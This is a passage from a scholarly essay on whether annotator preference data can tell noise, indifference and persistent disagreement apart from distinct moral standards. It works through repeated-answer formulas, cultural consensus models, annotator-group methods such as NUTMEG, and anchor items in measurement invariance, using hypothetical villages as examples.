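| 70% always prefer A and 30% always prefer B | 0.84 | 0 | 70% | 0% | 0% |

It would make sense for an AI developer to average the answers if everyone wavers, give different users different responses if people are firmly divided, and ask for more detail if many have no preference.

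The fair-coin assumption is generous, because undecided people may share a bias. Suppose that 50 percent prefer A, 10 percent prefer B, and the undecided 40 percent all choose A because it looks more polished. The forced share for A is then 90 percent, and a researcher who trusts the formula calculates μ = 0.8 when the true value is 0.4. Shuffling the order of the responses would correct for a habit of picking the left-hand one, but not for a bias toward polish.

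Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data generated from the model itself. A rule that used only forced choices identified the kind of population little better than chance, while one that also used repeated answers and abstentions was usually right. These tests confirm the algebra, but they don't show that real annotators have fixed types or toss fair coins.

### Asking the same person twice

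When α = 0, everyone has a strict preference whenever she answers. If 70 percent of choices are then for A, two people drawn at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, whichever population they come from. In general, this probability is (1 − μ²)/2.

The probability that one person gives two different answers depends on how firm she is. Someone of type *z* contradicts herself with probability (1 − *m*(*z*)²)/2, which averages to (1 − μ² − τ)/2 over the population. Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves τ/2, so

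τ = 2 × (disagreement between people − disagreement of people with themselves).

If people contradict themselves 42 percent of the time, as often as they contradict one another, then τ = 0 and there is no persistent disagreement. If they contradict themselves 20 percent of the time, τ = 2 × (0.42 − 0.20) = 0.44. If they never contradict themselves, τ = 0.84, the most that a 70–30 split allows. The formula also holds when α is above zero, because undecided people's coin-toss answers count as self-contradiction.

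Three in ten people in a survey could reject the majority's answer even if there is no lasting disagreement, which matters for descriptive relativism. The Moral Machine records contain almost no repeated answers, so they can't rule this out for any single dilemma.

A researcher who knows where the annotators live can put a lower limit on τ without repeated answers. Suppose that half of them come from Hill and half from River, and that 90 percent of Hill people but only 50 percent of River people choose A. The average of *m*(*z*) is then 0.8 in Hill and 0 in River. The variance between those two averages is 0.16, and differences among individuals within a village can only add to it, so τ is at least 0.16. The researcher can't tell from these data why River is evenly split. It may contain two firm camps, or nobody there may have a settled view, and in either case it would be hard to attribute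 a single view to River.

Repeating a question once determines τ but not the whole distribution of types. For example, τ is 0.44 both in the population with 50 percent firmly for A, 10 percent firmly for B and 40 percent wavering, and in one where about 76 percent of people choose A 89 percent of the time and the rest choose it 11 percent of the time. Asking everyone a third time would begin to separate the two, because 55 percent of the first population would choose A all three times, against 53 percent of the second. But *d* answers per person determine only the first *d* moments of the distribution, which are the averages of *m*(*z*), *m*(*z*)² and so on up to *m*(*z*)^*d*. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that for any fixed *d*, two populations can share all *d* moments and still differ over which option has the higher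 average value.

### Allowing people not to choose

Repeating a question cannot by itself distinguish people who waver between two views from people who have no preference. In the table, both populations with τ = 0.44 give the same answers when forced to choose, however often a researcher asks, but they answer differently when allowed to abstain. In the population where 40 percent waver, nobody abstains and 70 percent choose A. In the population where 40 percent have no preference, those people abstain, 50 percent choose A and 10 percent choose B. The share who abstain is α, and the share for A minus the share for B is still μ.

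Abstention doesn't reveal τ. If 40 percent of answers are abstentions, they could all come from the same people or from everyone some of the time. Researchers need both repeated answers and an abstain option to determine all three quantities.

Even then, α combines very different states of mind. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person as having several priorities, each of which she regards as authoritative. In its example, a runaway trolley will kill either her mother or a thousand strangers. Her wish to save as many people as possible conflicts with her wish to protect her family, and she may have no way to resolve the conflict. If the trolley will instead hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, none of her priorities favours one over the other. She might abstain in both cases, from conflict in the first and indifference in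 the second.

When a form forces her to choose, the data depend on how she resolves the conflict. If she picks arbitrarily, she will contradict herself half the time and look indifferent. If she always falls back on protecting family, she will look completely certain, and her answers will raise the measured τ if other people fall back on something else. Flanigan and Si found in simulations that such habits could mislead an algorithm designed for ordinary noisy choices. Letting people report indecision greatly reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities, even when the reports did not distinguish conflict from indifference.

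Flanigan and Si's model also covers priorities about a whole set of decisions. Suppose a woman in River cares most that the village treats rich and poor offenders alike. She could accept either verdict about one man and one bag, depending on what happened to other people who made the same mistake. They proved that comparisons of single cases cannot reveal the most strongly interdependent priorities of this kind, even to a researcher who suspects they exist. Two communities could therefore answer every question about single cases identically and still hold different standards of fairness.

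A single valid standard could require people both to save lives and to protect their families, and could leave some conflicts between these duties unresolved. Conflict within a person therefore does not by itself show that several standards are valid.

### Choosing among three answers

Researchers can also learn more from one answer per person by offering more options. Chidambaram and colleagues assumed that each annotator values a response by a weighted sum of its known features, such as how lenient it is. She then chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, which for two options is the Bradley–Terry model. They asked whether one choice from each of an unlimited number of annotators would be enough to determine how the weights are distributed among them.

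Combined choices between two options can fail to show that annotators hold opposing standards. Suppose half the annotators give leniency a weight of 2 and the other half give it a weight of −2. Whenever a lenient and a harsh response compete, the two halves cancel out and each response wins exactly 50 percent of the time. A population in which nobody cares about leniency would produce the same result for every possible pair.

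A choice among three responses that differ only in leniency reveals the two camps, because neither camp often chooses the middle response. If the responses have leniency scores of 0, 1 and 2, 87 percent of those who favour leniency choose the most lenient response, 12 percent the middle one and 2 percent the harshest. Those who favour harshness show the reverse pattern. Together, the two camps choose each extreme 44 percent of the time and the middle response only 12 percent of the time, while a population that doesn't care about leniency would choose each response a third of the time.

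The general result, which Chidambaram and colleagues took from work by the economist Jeremy Fox and his colleagues, is that choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of weights. Annotators need only name a favourite, not rank all the options. However, the result requires several assumptions:

- People choose according to the exponential formula, with values that are weighted sums of features the researcher already knows.
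- The features vary freely across the options, including in small steps around zero.
- The options that a person sees are unrelated to her weights. This fails if religious annotators, say, prefer to work on questions about religion.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the averages of their powers to determine the distribution. Most common distributions satisfy this.

Conclusions about how divided a population is depend heavily on the formula for choices. If some people pick a middle response only because it looks like a safe compromise, more people will choose it than the formula predicts, and a researcher who relies on the formula may conclude that the population is less divided than it is.

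Varied two-way comparisons can also reveal one person's weights if she answers enough of them, but she needs to answer more as the number of features grows. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this impractical for realistic models of language, which use a very large number of features.

They tried out the difference on simulated annotators with three invented personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each annotator made one choice. A method trained on three-way choices predicted the preferences of both opposite personalities with 58 percent accuracy, while the same method trained on two-way choices managed 52 and 55 percent. For the remaining personality, the three-way version did slightly worse. Models trained with knowledge of everyone's personality reached 71 to 77 percent, so a third option recovered only part of what was missing. (The word "ternary" can be confusing here. Guo,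 Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, use it for a comparison of two responses with a tie as the third possible answer, which is closer to an abstain button.)

### How strongly people prefer an answer

Anonymous comparisons also poorly measure how much people care. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which people compare short, medium and long summaries. A third of them value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0, and another third hold the reverse values. The rest value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. On average, short and long summaries are each worth about 1.33 and medium ones only 1. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the medium summary wins 50.3 percent of its comparisons against either alternative. Two thirds of the people care strongly about length, but their choices largely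 cancel out, so the mild preference of the rest decides the outcome.

Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal how options rank by average value if the population contains at least two types and the probability of a choice varies smoothly with the difference in value. They also showed that the usual statistical methods cannot use such data to estimate how widely values vary between types. Linking two choices by the same person makes that estimate possible, much as a repeated answer identifies τ. *The Sign Estimator*, a paper on the same problem, concludes that the standard method can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

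The top-ranked option can also depend on which comparisons the researcher included. Shirali and colleagues estimated how political groups valued the possible answers to 1,519 questions from American opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. For 306 of these questions, varying how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed the ranking that the standard method would produce. If a researcher uses anonymous comparisons to identify humanity's preferred answer to a moral question, the result may therefore depend partly on which comparisons the questionnaire included.

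### When people change their answers

The repeat formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent draws from the same fixed type. This assumption fails if she remembers her earlier answer or has changed her mind. If she chooses A four times out of five, it is also unclear whether she always prefers A but sometimes answers by mistake, or whether her preference itself varies.

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* reports a test of these possibilities on 28 people. The test concerned transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In one model, each person has a single transitive ranking but sometimes chooses against it by mistake. In the other, her ranking is always transitive but can change from one choice to the next. Everyone's choices were consistent with both models. A version of the single-ranking model that allowed only low error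 rates fitted poorly, and a Bayesian comparison favoured the model with changing rankings. The sample was small, but the result suggests that moral answers can vary a good deal without being chaotic. In the model of Saravanan and colleagues, choosing A four times out of five gives *m*(*z*) = 0.6 on either account, so τ does not depend on which account is right.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed a larger group for up to two weeks. They showed participants pairs of hypothetical patients and asked who should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as their number of dependants, their past violent crimes and the years of life they stood to gain. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the patients' positions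 so that participants would not recognise the repeats. They analysed the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

When a comparison was repeated, participants departed from their own most common answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. Two answers from the same participant would conflict more often than that. Someone who departs from her usual answer with probability 0.2 gives conflicting answers 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 percent of the time. Participants were less consistent on comparisons they found difficult and when they used many features, and somewhat less consistent when they took longer to decide, a pattern that carelessness alone would not obviously produce.

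Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's choices in each session. The models tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Many people relied on fewer features as the study went on, perhaps because they were tired and looking for shortcuts, or because they had worked out what mattered most to them. Others kept using many features but changed their relative importance from session to session. Keswani and colleagues concluded that choices alone, even over several sessions, do not show why someone changed.

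This undermines the use of repeats to measure τ. Suppose everyone judging the man with the bag is firm in the first session, with 70 percent for A and 30 percent for B. Before the next session, 10 percent of all annotators switch from A to B after talking to someone who lost a bag, and another 10 percent switch from B to A after making an honest mistake themselves. The overall split is still 70–30, but 20 percent of people have contradicted themselves. The formula gives τ = 0.44, the same value as if 40 percent of them had been tossing coins, even though the population was as divided in each session as a 70–30 split allows.

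Memory produces the opposite error. Suppose everyone really chooses A with probability 0.7 each time, so the true τ is zero, but half of them remember their earlier answer and repeat it to appear consistent. Self-contradiction then falls from 42 to 21 percent, and the formula gives τ = 0.42.

Asking the same question twice within a session and again weeks later would help distinguish changes of mind from random answers. People who have changed their minds should answer consistently within each session but differently between sessions, while people who answer at random should contradict themselves equally often in both cases. However, people remember their earlier answers most easily within a session, and may simply repeat them. Whether a disagreement counts as persistent also depends on how long the researcher waits before asking again, and a two-week study cannot show which differences would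 last for years.

### What a persistent difference leaves open

Suppose all these difficulties are overcome and, over several years, 70 percent of annotators always choose A, 30 percent always choose B, and nobody abstains. Noise cannot explain such a persistent disagreement, but the disagreement might still not be moral. Saravanan and colleagues point out that τ includes any stable difference between people, such as a different understanding of the task. Some of the 30 percent may take "to blame" to mean "obliged to return the bag and apologise", while agreeing with the 70 percent about everything else.

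If the 30 percent do understand the question in the same way as everyone else, they may have either a lasting bias or a different valid standard. Repeated answers, abstentions and rankings can't distinguish these explanations either, because universalists and relativists can sort people into the same stable types and explain those types differently.

Finding that τ is close to zero would mean that the apparent disagreement about the man with the bag is not evidence for descriptive relativism. But it would not show that one standard is valid for everyone, since people can share a mistake. A large α doesn't show that the question has no correct answer either, since people may abstain because they don't know the answer.

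## How statistical models count standards, and what the count means

If repeated questions show that thirty people in a hundred always blame the man with the bag, those thirty could be a group with its own answers to many moral questions, or scattered individuals who differ from their neighbours only on this one. Cultural consensus theory, a statistical method from anthropology, addresses this problem by treating a questionnaire as a test with an unknown answer key. The researcher tries to work out from the answers alone what the key is, how well each person knows it, and whether a single key is enough for everybody.

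### Grading a test without an answer key

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, wanted an objective way to decide what to believe when informants contradict one another. They drew on a study by the anthropologist James Boster, who led Aguaruna people through their gardens and asked them what kind of manioc each plant was. The people who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again, and Boster inferred that agreement is a sign of knowledge. Tennis players should likewise agree more about the rules of tennis than non-players do, because players know the correct answers and non-players have to guess.

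The resulting model, later known as the General Condorcet Model, makes three assumptions:

- The same answer key applies to everyone.
- People answer independently, so their answers resemble each other only because of the key.
- Each person has a fixed probability *D* of knowing the answer to any question. This is her competence.

A person with competence *D* knows the answer with probability *D* and otherwise picks one of the *L* options at random. She therefore gives the answer in the key with probability *D* + (1 − *D*)/*L*. With a competence of 0.7 and five options, that is 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76.

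Two people give the same answer if they both know it, and otherwise they match by luck one time in *L*. The probability that they match is therefore

*D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/*L*.

For yes-or-no questions, the corrected agreement between two people is twice their match rate minus 1, which equals *D*₁*D*₂, the product of their competences. In a hypothetical example, Ada, Ben and Cleo, who live in River, answer 100 yes-or-no questions about right and wrong.

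| Pair | Same answer | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | 77 | 0.54 |
| Ada and Cleo | 68 | 0.36 |
| Ben and Cleo | 62 | 0.24 |

The square of Ada's competence is the product of her two corrected agreements divided by the corrected agreement between Ben and Cleo: 0.54 × 0.36 / 0.24 = 0.81. Her competence is therefore 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.6 for Ben and 0.4 for Cleo, and the researcher doesn't need to know any of the correct answers to do it.

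She can then infer the key. Ada matches the key 95 percent of the time, Ben 80 percent and Cleo 70 percent. Suppose Ada says that the man with the bag is not to blame, and the other two say that he is. If Ada matches the key here, these three answers have probability 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.057. If Ben and Cleo match it, the probability is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.028. If the two possible answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now about two to one in favour of Ada's, even though the others outvoted her.

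Competences of −0.9, −0.6 and −0.4 would have the same squares. The key would then contain the opposite of every inferred answer, and Ada would be wrong 95 percent of the time. Romney and colleagues rule this out by not allowing negative competences. That is reasonable if the key records what River people believe, since most of them can hardly be wrong about what most of them believe. If the key were supposed to record what is morally right, using the same rule would mean assuming that people do better than chance at moral questions. The same difficulty arises with Armstrong and Mindermann's poker player, whose behaviour fits two opposite goals.

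### Testing for a single key

With three people, the model needs all three pairwise rates of agreement to estimate the three unknown competences, which leaves nothing to test. Adding a fourth person gives six rates for four competences, so the data can fail to fit a single answer key. According to Romney and colleagues, such a failure means that the questions do not belong to a culturally defined subject, the informants do not share knowledge of it, or something else has gone wrong.

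Researchers usually test for a single key by putting the corrected agreements in a table with a row and a column for each person. If there is one key, each entry is the product of the two people's competences, so a single pattern accounts for the whole table. The table's eigenvalues measure how much each independent pattern contributes, and with one key the largest should be much bigger than the rest. A common rule is to infer one key if the largest eigenvalue is at least three times the next.

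Hill and River show what this rule can miss. Suppose a researcher questions equal numbers of people from the two villages, and everyone knows 80 percent of her own village's answers. The two villages' keys agree on a share *s* of the yes-or-no questions, where *s* is at least half. Two people from the same village then have a corrected agreement of 0.64. For people from different villages it is 0.64 × (2*s* − 1), because they tend to disagree wherever the keys do. Apart from sampling noise, the ratio of the two largest eigenvalues is

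*s* / (1 − *s*).

If the keys differ on 40 of 100 questions, the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the villages do not count as a single culture under the rule. If the researcher then adds 100 questions on which the villages agree, such as whether it is wrong to poison a well, the keys agree on 160 of the 200 questions and the ratio rises to 4. The same people now count as one culture, even though none of them has changed her mind.

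Redundant questions can have the opposite effect. Băbeanu (2021) studied tables of similarity between people and found eigenvalues that differed from those expected if only the overall frequency of each answer mattered. These may reflect subtle cultural groups, but he warned that they could also come from arbitrary overlap between the questions. If a questionnaire contained ten versions of the bag story, people who differ on that one point could look like two cultures.

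The mix of people sampled also affects the result. With the original 100 questions but 90 people from Hill and 10 from River, the ratio is about 9.5, well above the threshold. River people would then appear to know the answers only about 18 percent of the time, because the analysis scores them mostly against Hill's answer key. A minority with its own standard would look like people who had failed to learn the majority's.

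Asking the same questions again, as Boster did, could correct this mistake. Someone who knew 18 percent of the answers and guessed the rest again each time would contradict herself on about 41 percent of the questions. Someone who knew 80 percent of River's answers would contradict herself on only about 10 percent. If River people showed the lower rate, the researcher could conclude that they differ from Hill people in a lasting way.

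### Inferring the number of keys

Later models allow several keys and estimate how many there are. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, developed one for ratings on a continuous scale. In their model each person belongs to one culture, which has a consensus rating for every item. Her own judgement is that consensus plus a random error, which is smaller for competent people and larger for difficult items. She then turns the judgement into a mark on the scale:

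mark = scale habit × (consensus + error) + shift habit.

The scale habit describes whether she prefers the ends of the scale or the middle, and the shift habit describes whether she tends to mark high or low. (The equation applies after a transformation that stretches the bounded scale into an unbounded one.)

Gürkan and Suchow also used neural networks to turn each item into a list of numbers, and they calculated a culture's consensus from those numbers. They could then predict ratings of items that the model had not been trained on. They inferred the number of cultures, rather than fixing it in advance, by using a Dirichlet process, which is a prior over all the ways of dividing people into groups.

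They fitted the model to 40 data sets in which people had rated the funniness of jokes, the healthiness of foods, the riskiness of technologies and activities, the effectiveness of leaders, and the impressions that computer-generated faces made on them. A single culture was never the best fit. The most probable number of cultures ranged from 2 to 12, with an average of just under 5. Allowing several cultures raised the average share of variation that the model explained from 33 to 41 percent and reduced the average prediction error from 0.22 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

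These gains are evidence that people differ in structured ways, but the number of cultures is harder to interpret. The model found 12 cultures among people rating jokes, yet it explained 27 percent of the variation with or without them. It found two among just 19 experts on healthy food, again with no gain. It also found five in judgements of hair colour, probably because raters drew the line between brown and blond in different places or used the scale differently, not because hair colour is relative to five standards.

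For the leadership ratings, which came from 210 people, Gürkan and Suchow also removed the model's terms one at a time to see how much each contributed.

| Version of the model | Cultures found | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 6 | 35% |
| Everyone has the same scale habit | 1 | 31% |
| Everyone has the same shift habit | 2 | 25% |
| All items are equally difficult | 8 | 24% |
| Everyone is equally competent | 10 | 23% |

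The number of cultures found in the same ratings therefore ranges from one to ten, depending on which other differences between people and items the model includes. In their main comparison, Gürkan and Suchow give 7 for the full model. The full model explains the most, which is a reason to prefer its count, but the version with a single culture explains nearly as much.

The number of groups a model finds also depends on its prior. A Dirichlet process has a concentration parameter that determines how readily it creates new groups. Before any ratings are considered, a concentration of 0.1 implies fewer than 2 groups among 210 people on average, while 1 implies about 6 and 3 implies about 13. The expected number also rises with sample size, so a concentration of 1 implies about 8 groups among 2,000 people. The data can override these expectations if they are strong enough. Gürkan and Suchow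 also proposed a faster method, which starts a new culture whenever someone's ratings correlate too weakly with the consensus of every existing one. The researcher sets this threshold, and requiring a nearly perfect correlation would put almost everyone in a separate culture.

*Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2024) later applied a version of the model without neural networks to a survey of 2,105 American adults. In September 2021, the respondents had answered 62 questions about artificial intelligence, including some about whether particular uses were responsible. The model sorted them into four cultures with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 members. Demographic features and location explained little about who belonged to which culture. The most divisive question was whether automating manufacturing jobs is a responsible use of the technology. The four cultures' consensus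 answers to it were 0.18, 0.75, 0.02 and 0.94 on a scale from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive).

The two smallest cultures give suspiciously uniform answers. Gürkan and Suchow list the most divisive item from each of five groups of questions. On all five, one culture's consensus is between 0.01 and 0.04, and the other's is between 0.89 and 0.97. Their members may really be pessimists and enthusiasts, or they may have ticked the same end of every scale to finish quickly. The shift habit is meant to capture that kind of answering. But a shift shared by all of a culture's members, like the constant bias in Hill and River, predicts the same answers as a different consensus would, so only the prior on the shifts favours one description over the other.

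### Known groups and individual error

Researchers who already know which groups people belong to can try to separate a group's shared answers from its members' individual mistakes. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) does this for the labels that annotators give to texts, such as "polite" or "rude". Earlier methods inferred a single true label for each text and treated every departure from it as an error. NUTMEG infers a true label for each text within each subpopulation, such as men or women. In its model, an annotator either gives her subpopulation's label or "spams", meaning that she picks a label out of personal habit, regardless of the text. Any departure from the subpopulation's label counts as spam, deliberate or not.

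Ivey and colleagues first simulated 150 annotators, 80 percent in a majority and 20 percent in a minority, who labelled 500 items, with five labels per item. As the groups disagreed about more items, five methods that infer a single label became worse at recovering the minority's view. NUTMEG recovered both views, although it was less accurate for the minority. Raising the spam rate from zero to 25 percent lowered its accuracy for the minority by about 4 percent. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the most similar older method.

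Small groups need much more data. Five labels per item were enough for 92 percent accuracy when the minority made up 30 percent of annotators, but even 15 were not enough when it made up 10 percent. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement between groups that rarely differed and underestimated it between groups that nearly always did, so a small estimated difference may be an artefact.

Ivey and colleagues then used real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping the annotators by gender, age, race and education in separate runs. They trained language models on the resulting labels and tested how well the models predicted the labels of new annotators in each group. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted better than those trained on single labels or the raw data. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly, and Ivey and colleagues inferred that the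 groups did not disagree systematically about it.

NUTMEG can filter out an individual's errors, but it keeps errors that a whole subpopulation shares. Suppose everyone in River has heard a false rumour that the man with the bag is a habitual thief, and they all blame him. NUTMEG would infer that "to blame" is River's true label and that the annotators who gave it are reliable. If one River woman knew the rumour was false and excused the man, NUTMEG would treat her as a spammer. If she departs from River's answers on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions, she matches them as often, on average, as someone who guesses on 60 and gives River's answer on the other 40. The same would happen to a dissenter in the culture that Kim, Donaldson and Hooker imagined, which assigns less value to members of an ethnic minority.

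The simulations cannot reveal this problem, because Ivey and colleagues defined the true label as whatever the simulated subpopulation believed. The model's results also depend on the groups that the researcher supplies. If she sorts people from Hill and River by gender instead of village, men and women may receive the same labels, and the answers of whichever village is outnumbered will count as spam. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement between annotators, warn that a person's group does not reliably predict her labels. (Similarly, the Moral Machine clusters were made up of whole countries, so they could not show a division that runs through every country.)

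In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) grouped annotators by how often they agreed rather than by demographic category. They used 40 data sets, in 18 languages, of texts labelled for sentiment, emotion or hate speech. They chose the number of groups rather than inferring it. They based it on the smallest number of annotators who had labelled any one text, preferred odd numbers to prevent tied votes, and noted that computing resources could also influence the choice. They used three groups in almost every data set where they applied the method, and five in one.

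For sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, Belay and colleagues sorted 11 annotators into three groups. They scored every model by how well it predicted the majority's label. A model trained on the majority's labels scored 23.5 out of 100, while models trained on the three groups' labels scored between 51.4 and 71.8. The improvement shows that keeping the groups separate during training helped predict the majority's label, but not that the annotators had three perspectives, since the method would have produced three groups whatever they thought.

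### From shared answers to valid standards

Suppose a model finds two sets of consensus answers in Hill and River, and the result holds up under different questions, samples and priors. As with the villages' average ratings, both sets may be valid, or at least one may be mistaken. Gürkan and Suchow found two cultures among lay people judging how healthy foods are. Whether a food is healthy depends at least partly on its effect on the body, so the two cultures cannot both be right where they contradict each other about that effect. The statistics do not distinguish this case from one in which both cultures are right.

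If the model finds only one set of consensus answers, those answers may be true, conventional or mistaken. When everyone who knows about manioc gives a plant the same name, that name is correct by convention. But if everyone in a village believes that whales are fish, the answer key the model infers will contain that mistake, and the most confident believers may receive the highest competence scores. Romney and colleagues could check the inferred key because they tried their model on a general-knowledge test whose answers they already knew, but a researcher who asks moral questions has no known answers to check against.

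Whether people's answers are independent given the key, as the model requires, also depends on what the key represents. Suppose everyone in River learned from their grandparents that a loss is a loss. People's answers can be independent given the key if the key is what the grandparents taught, but not if the key is the moral truth, because the grandparents' teaching is then a common cause besides the key. If a thousand people repeat the lesson, their answers are good evidence of what the lesson was, but they are not a thousand separate observations of whether it is correct.

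Supporters of these models can reply that the models are only meant to recover shared belief. Romney and colleagues set out to find the correct answers to cultural questions. The University of Manchester's *Cultural consensus analysis* credits them with showing when agreement equals knowledge, but its examples are subjects such as the medicinal uses of plants, the names of ethnic groups and good things to do at the weekend. Gürkan and Suchow left out subjects they considered fully objective or fully subjective, and their 2024 paper states that agreement does not always mean accuracy. Xu and Jurgens likewise found that most evaluations of fairness in this field describe how groups differ without judging what would be fair.

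The reply defends the models well, although words such as "truth", "competence" and "spam" can make readers forget it. The reply also limits what the number of cultures can show. Several stable sets of consensus answers to moral questions would support descriptive relativism if the differences concerned important matters and did not come from misunderstandings or from how people use rating scales. They would not establish that each set is valid for the group that holds it.

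Consensus answers also don't reveal where a community is wrong by its own standard. If River's code includes the principle that nobody should suffer for something he could not have known, River people violate their own code when they agree to punish the man with the bag. Gürkan and Suchow compare the original consensus theory to a lookup table, which stores a separate answer for each question. Such a table records what River people say about the principle and about the man, but it doesn't show that the two answers conflict or which one River people would give up if they noticed.

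## What would have to be assumed to tell bias from a different standard

A statistical model can show that Hill and River have different consensus answers, but not whether either village is biased. Test designers and survey researchers face a similar problem when they compare groups that may use a test or scale differently. Their methods for separating bias from real differences all rest on assumptions that must come from outside the answers. Such a method can help with the moral dispute only if universalists and relativists could both accept its assumptions without first agreeing on who is right.

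### Anchor questions

If city pupils do worse than rural pupils on one question in a mathematics test, they may be weaker at mathematics on average, or the question may be about tractor gears. Test designers call it differential item functioning when people from different groups who are equally good at what the test measures have different chances of getting a question right.

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, explain why answers alone cannot separate the two possibilities. In a simple version of the usual model,

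log-odds of a "yes" = *t* + *d*_j + *s*_gj.

The log-odds is the logarithm of the probability of a "yes" divided by the probability of a "no". The person's level of the measured trait is *t*, and *d*_j describes how readily question *j* draws a "yes" from anybody. The last term, *s*_gj, is an extra shift on that question for members of group *g*. Now raise *t* by any amount *c* for everyone in the group, and lower all the group's shifts by *c*:

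(*t* + *c*) + *d*_j + (*s*_gj − *c*) = *t* + *d*_j + *s*_gj.

A higher trait throughout the group gives every set of answers exactly the same probability as an equal shift in all of the group's questions, so the answers can't distinguish the two. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) adds that for two large groups and at least three questions, this is the only ambiguity in a model of this kind. One further number would resolve it. Test designers usually get that number from an anchor item, a question on which they assume the group's shift is zero.

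A wrong anchor changes the conclusion without making the model fit any worse. Wallin and Huang give an example with five questions, which could be yes-or-no questions put to Hill and River. The first two rows below use their numbers, and the third applies another common restriction to the same case.

| Assumption | River's average trait compared with Hill's | River's shifts on the five questions |
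|---|---|---|
| The first question is unbiased | The same | 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 |
| The fifth question is unbiased | 0.8 higher | −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2, 0 |
| The shifts average out to zero | 0.28 higher | −0.28, −0.28, −0.28, 0.32, 0.52 |

The data do determine how the questions compare. In every row, River's shift on the fifth question is 0.8 higher than its shift on the first. At least one of the two questions therefore works differently in the two villages, but the data don't show which.

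Researchers who have no trusted anchor often assume that most questions are unbiased. They choose the value of *c* that minimizes the total size of the shifts, ignoring their signs, which here gives the first row. This method would give wrong results if most questions were biased. With true shifts of 0, 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, it would estimate no bias in the three biased questions and a bias of −0.7 in the two unbiased ones. Wallin and Huang stress that the responses alone cannot justify such a restriction.

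The right anchor depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A psychologist may only want to know how much people in each of two countries value loyalty. The trait is then the strength of that value, and a shift is anything else that affects the answers, such as a translation that sounds more forceful than the original. A good anchor is a statement that people in both countries understand and answer the same way. Neither side of the moral dispute has a reason to object to this requirement, and researchers can partly check whether a statement meets it. Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues describe such a check for one set of moral statements in *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages*. One team translated the statements, a second team translated them back into English, and the two teams discussed the discrepancies. Two fluent speakers from outside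 academia then described how they understood the new version.

A universalist and a relativist also want to know whether people value loyalty as much as the standard valid for them requires. For that, the anchor would have to be a question that River people are known to answer correctly. Perhaps both sides would agree that torturing a child for fun is wrong in either village. That anchor would determine the size of a shift that applied equally to every question, but no such shift could account for all the gaps between Hill and River. The remaining gaps could be biases on particular questions or differences between two valid standards, and an anchor can't distinguish them.

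### Testing a moral questionnaire in many countries

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it works the same way in every group. Psychologists test for this in stages:

- Configural invariance means that the same statements belong together everywhere. People who agree with one statement about loyalty, for example, tend to agree with the others.
- Metric invariance means that each statement is also tied equally closely to the underlying value.
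- Scalar invariance means, in addition, that people who hold the value equally strongly give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Researchers need at least approximate scalar invariance to compare countries' averages.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard instrument in moral psychology, originally measured concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports that this five-part structure works well in Western samples, but that the statistical model failed to converge in a study of 27 countries. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports that the same five parts appeared when a short form was used in 30 societies, although the ties between statements and values differed between Western and non-Western cultures.

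The questionnaire's developers published a second version in 2023. It has 36 statements and splits fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute. They tested it on 3,902 people, about 200 in each of 19 countries, including Japan, Kenya, Peru and Saudi Arabia. They used a method called alignment, which needs no trusted anchor. It estimates the country averages that leave many statements working almost alike across countries and only a few working very differently. For each value, they counted how often a country's answers to a statement were higher or lower than the strength of that value there would predict.

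| Value | Share of statement-and-country pairs that did not match |
|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 11.4% |
| Authority | 16.7% |
| Equality | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 24.6% |
| Purity | 39.5% |

By convention, up to 25 percent is acceptable. The developers concluded that researchers can compare countries on the first five values but should be cautious about purity. The purity statement least comparable across countries was that people should treat the human body like a temple that houses something sacred.

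Loyalty passed only narrowly, and the method assumes that most statements work alike. If people in one country agreed with any praise of loyalty because it sounds respectable, their answers to all the loyalty statements would rise equally. Researchers using alignment would then find no mismatch and would conclude that these people value loyalty more.

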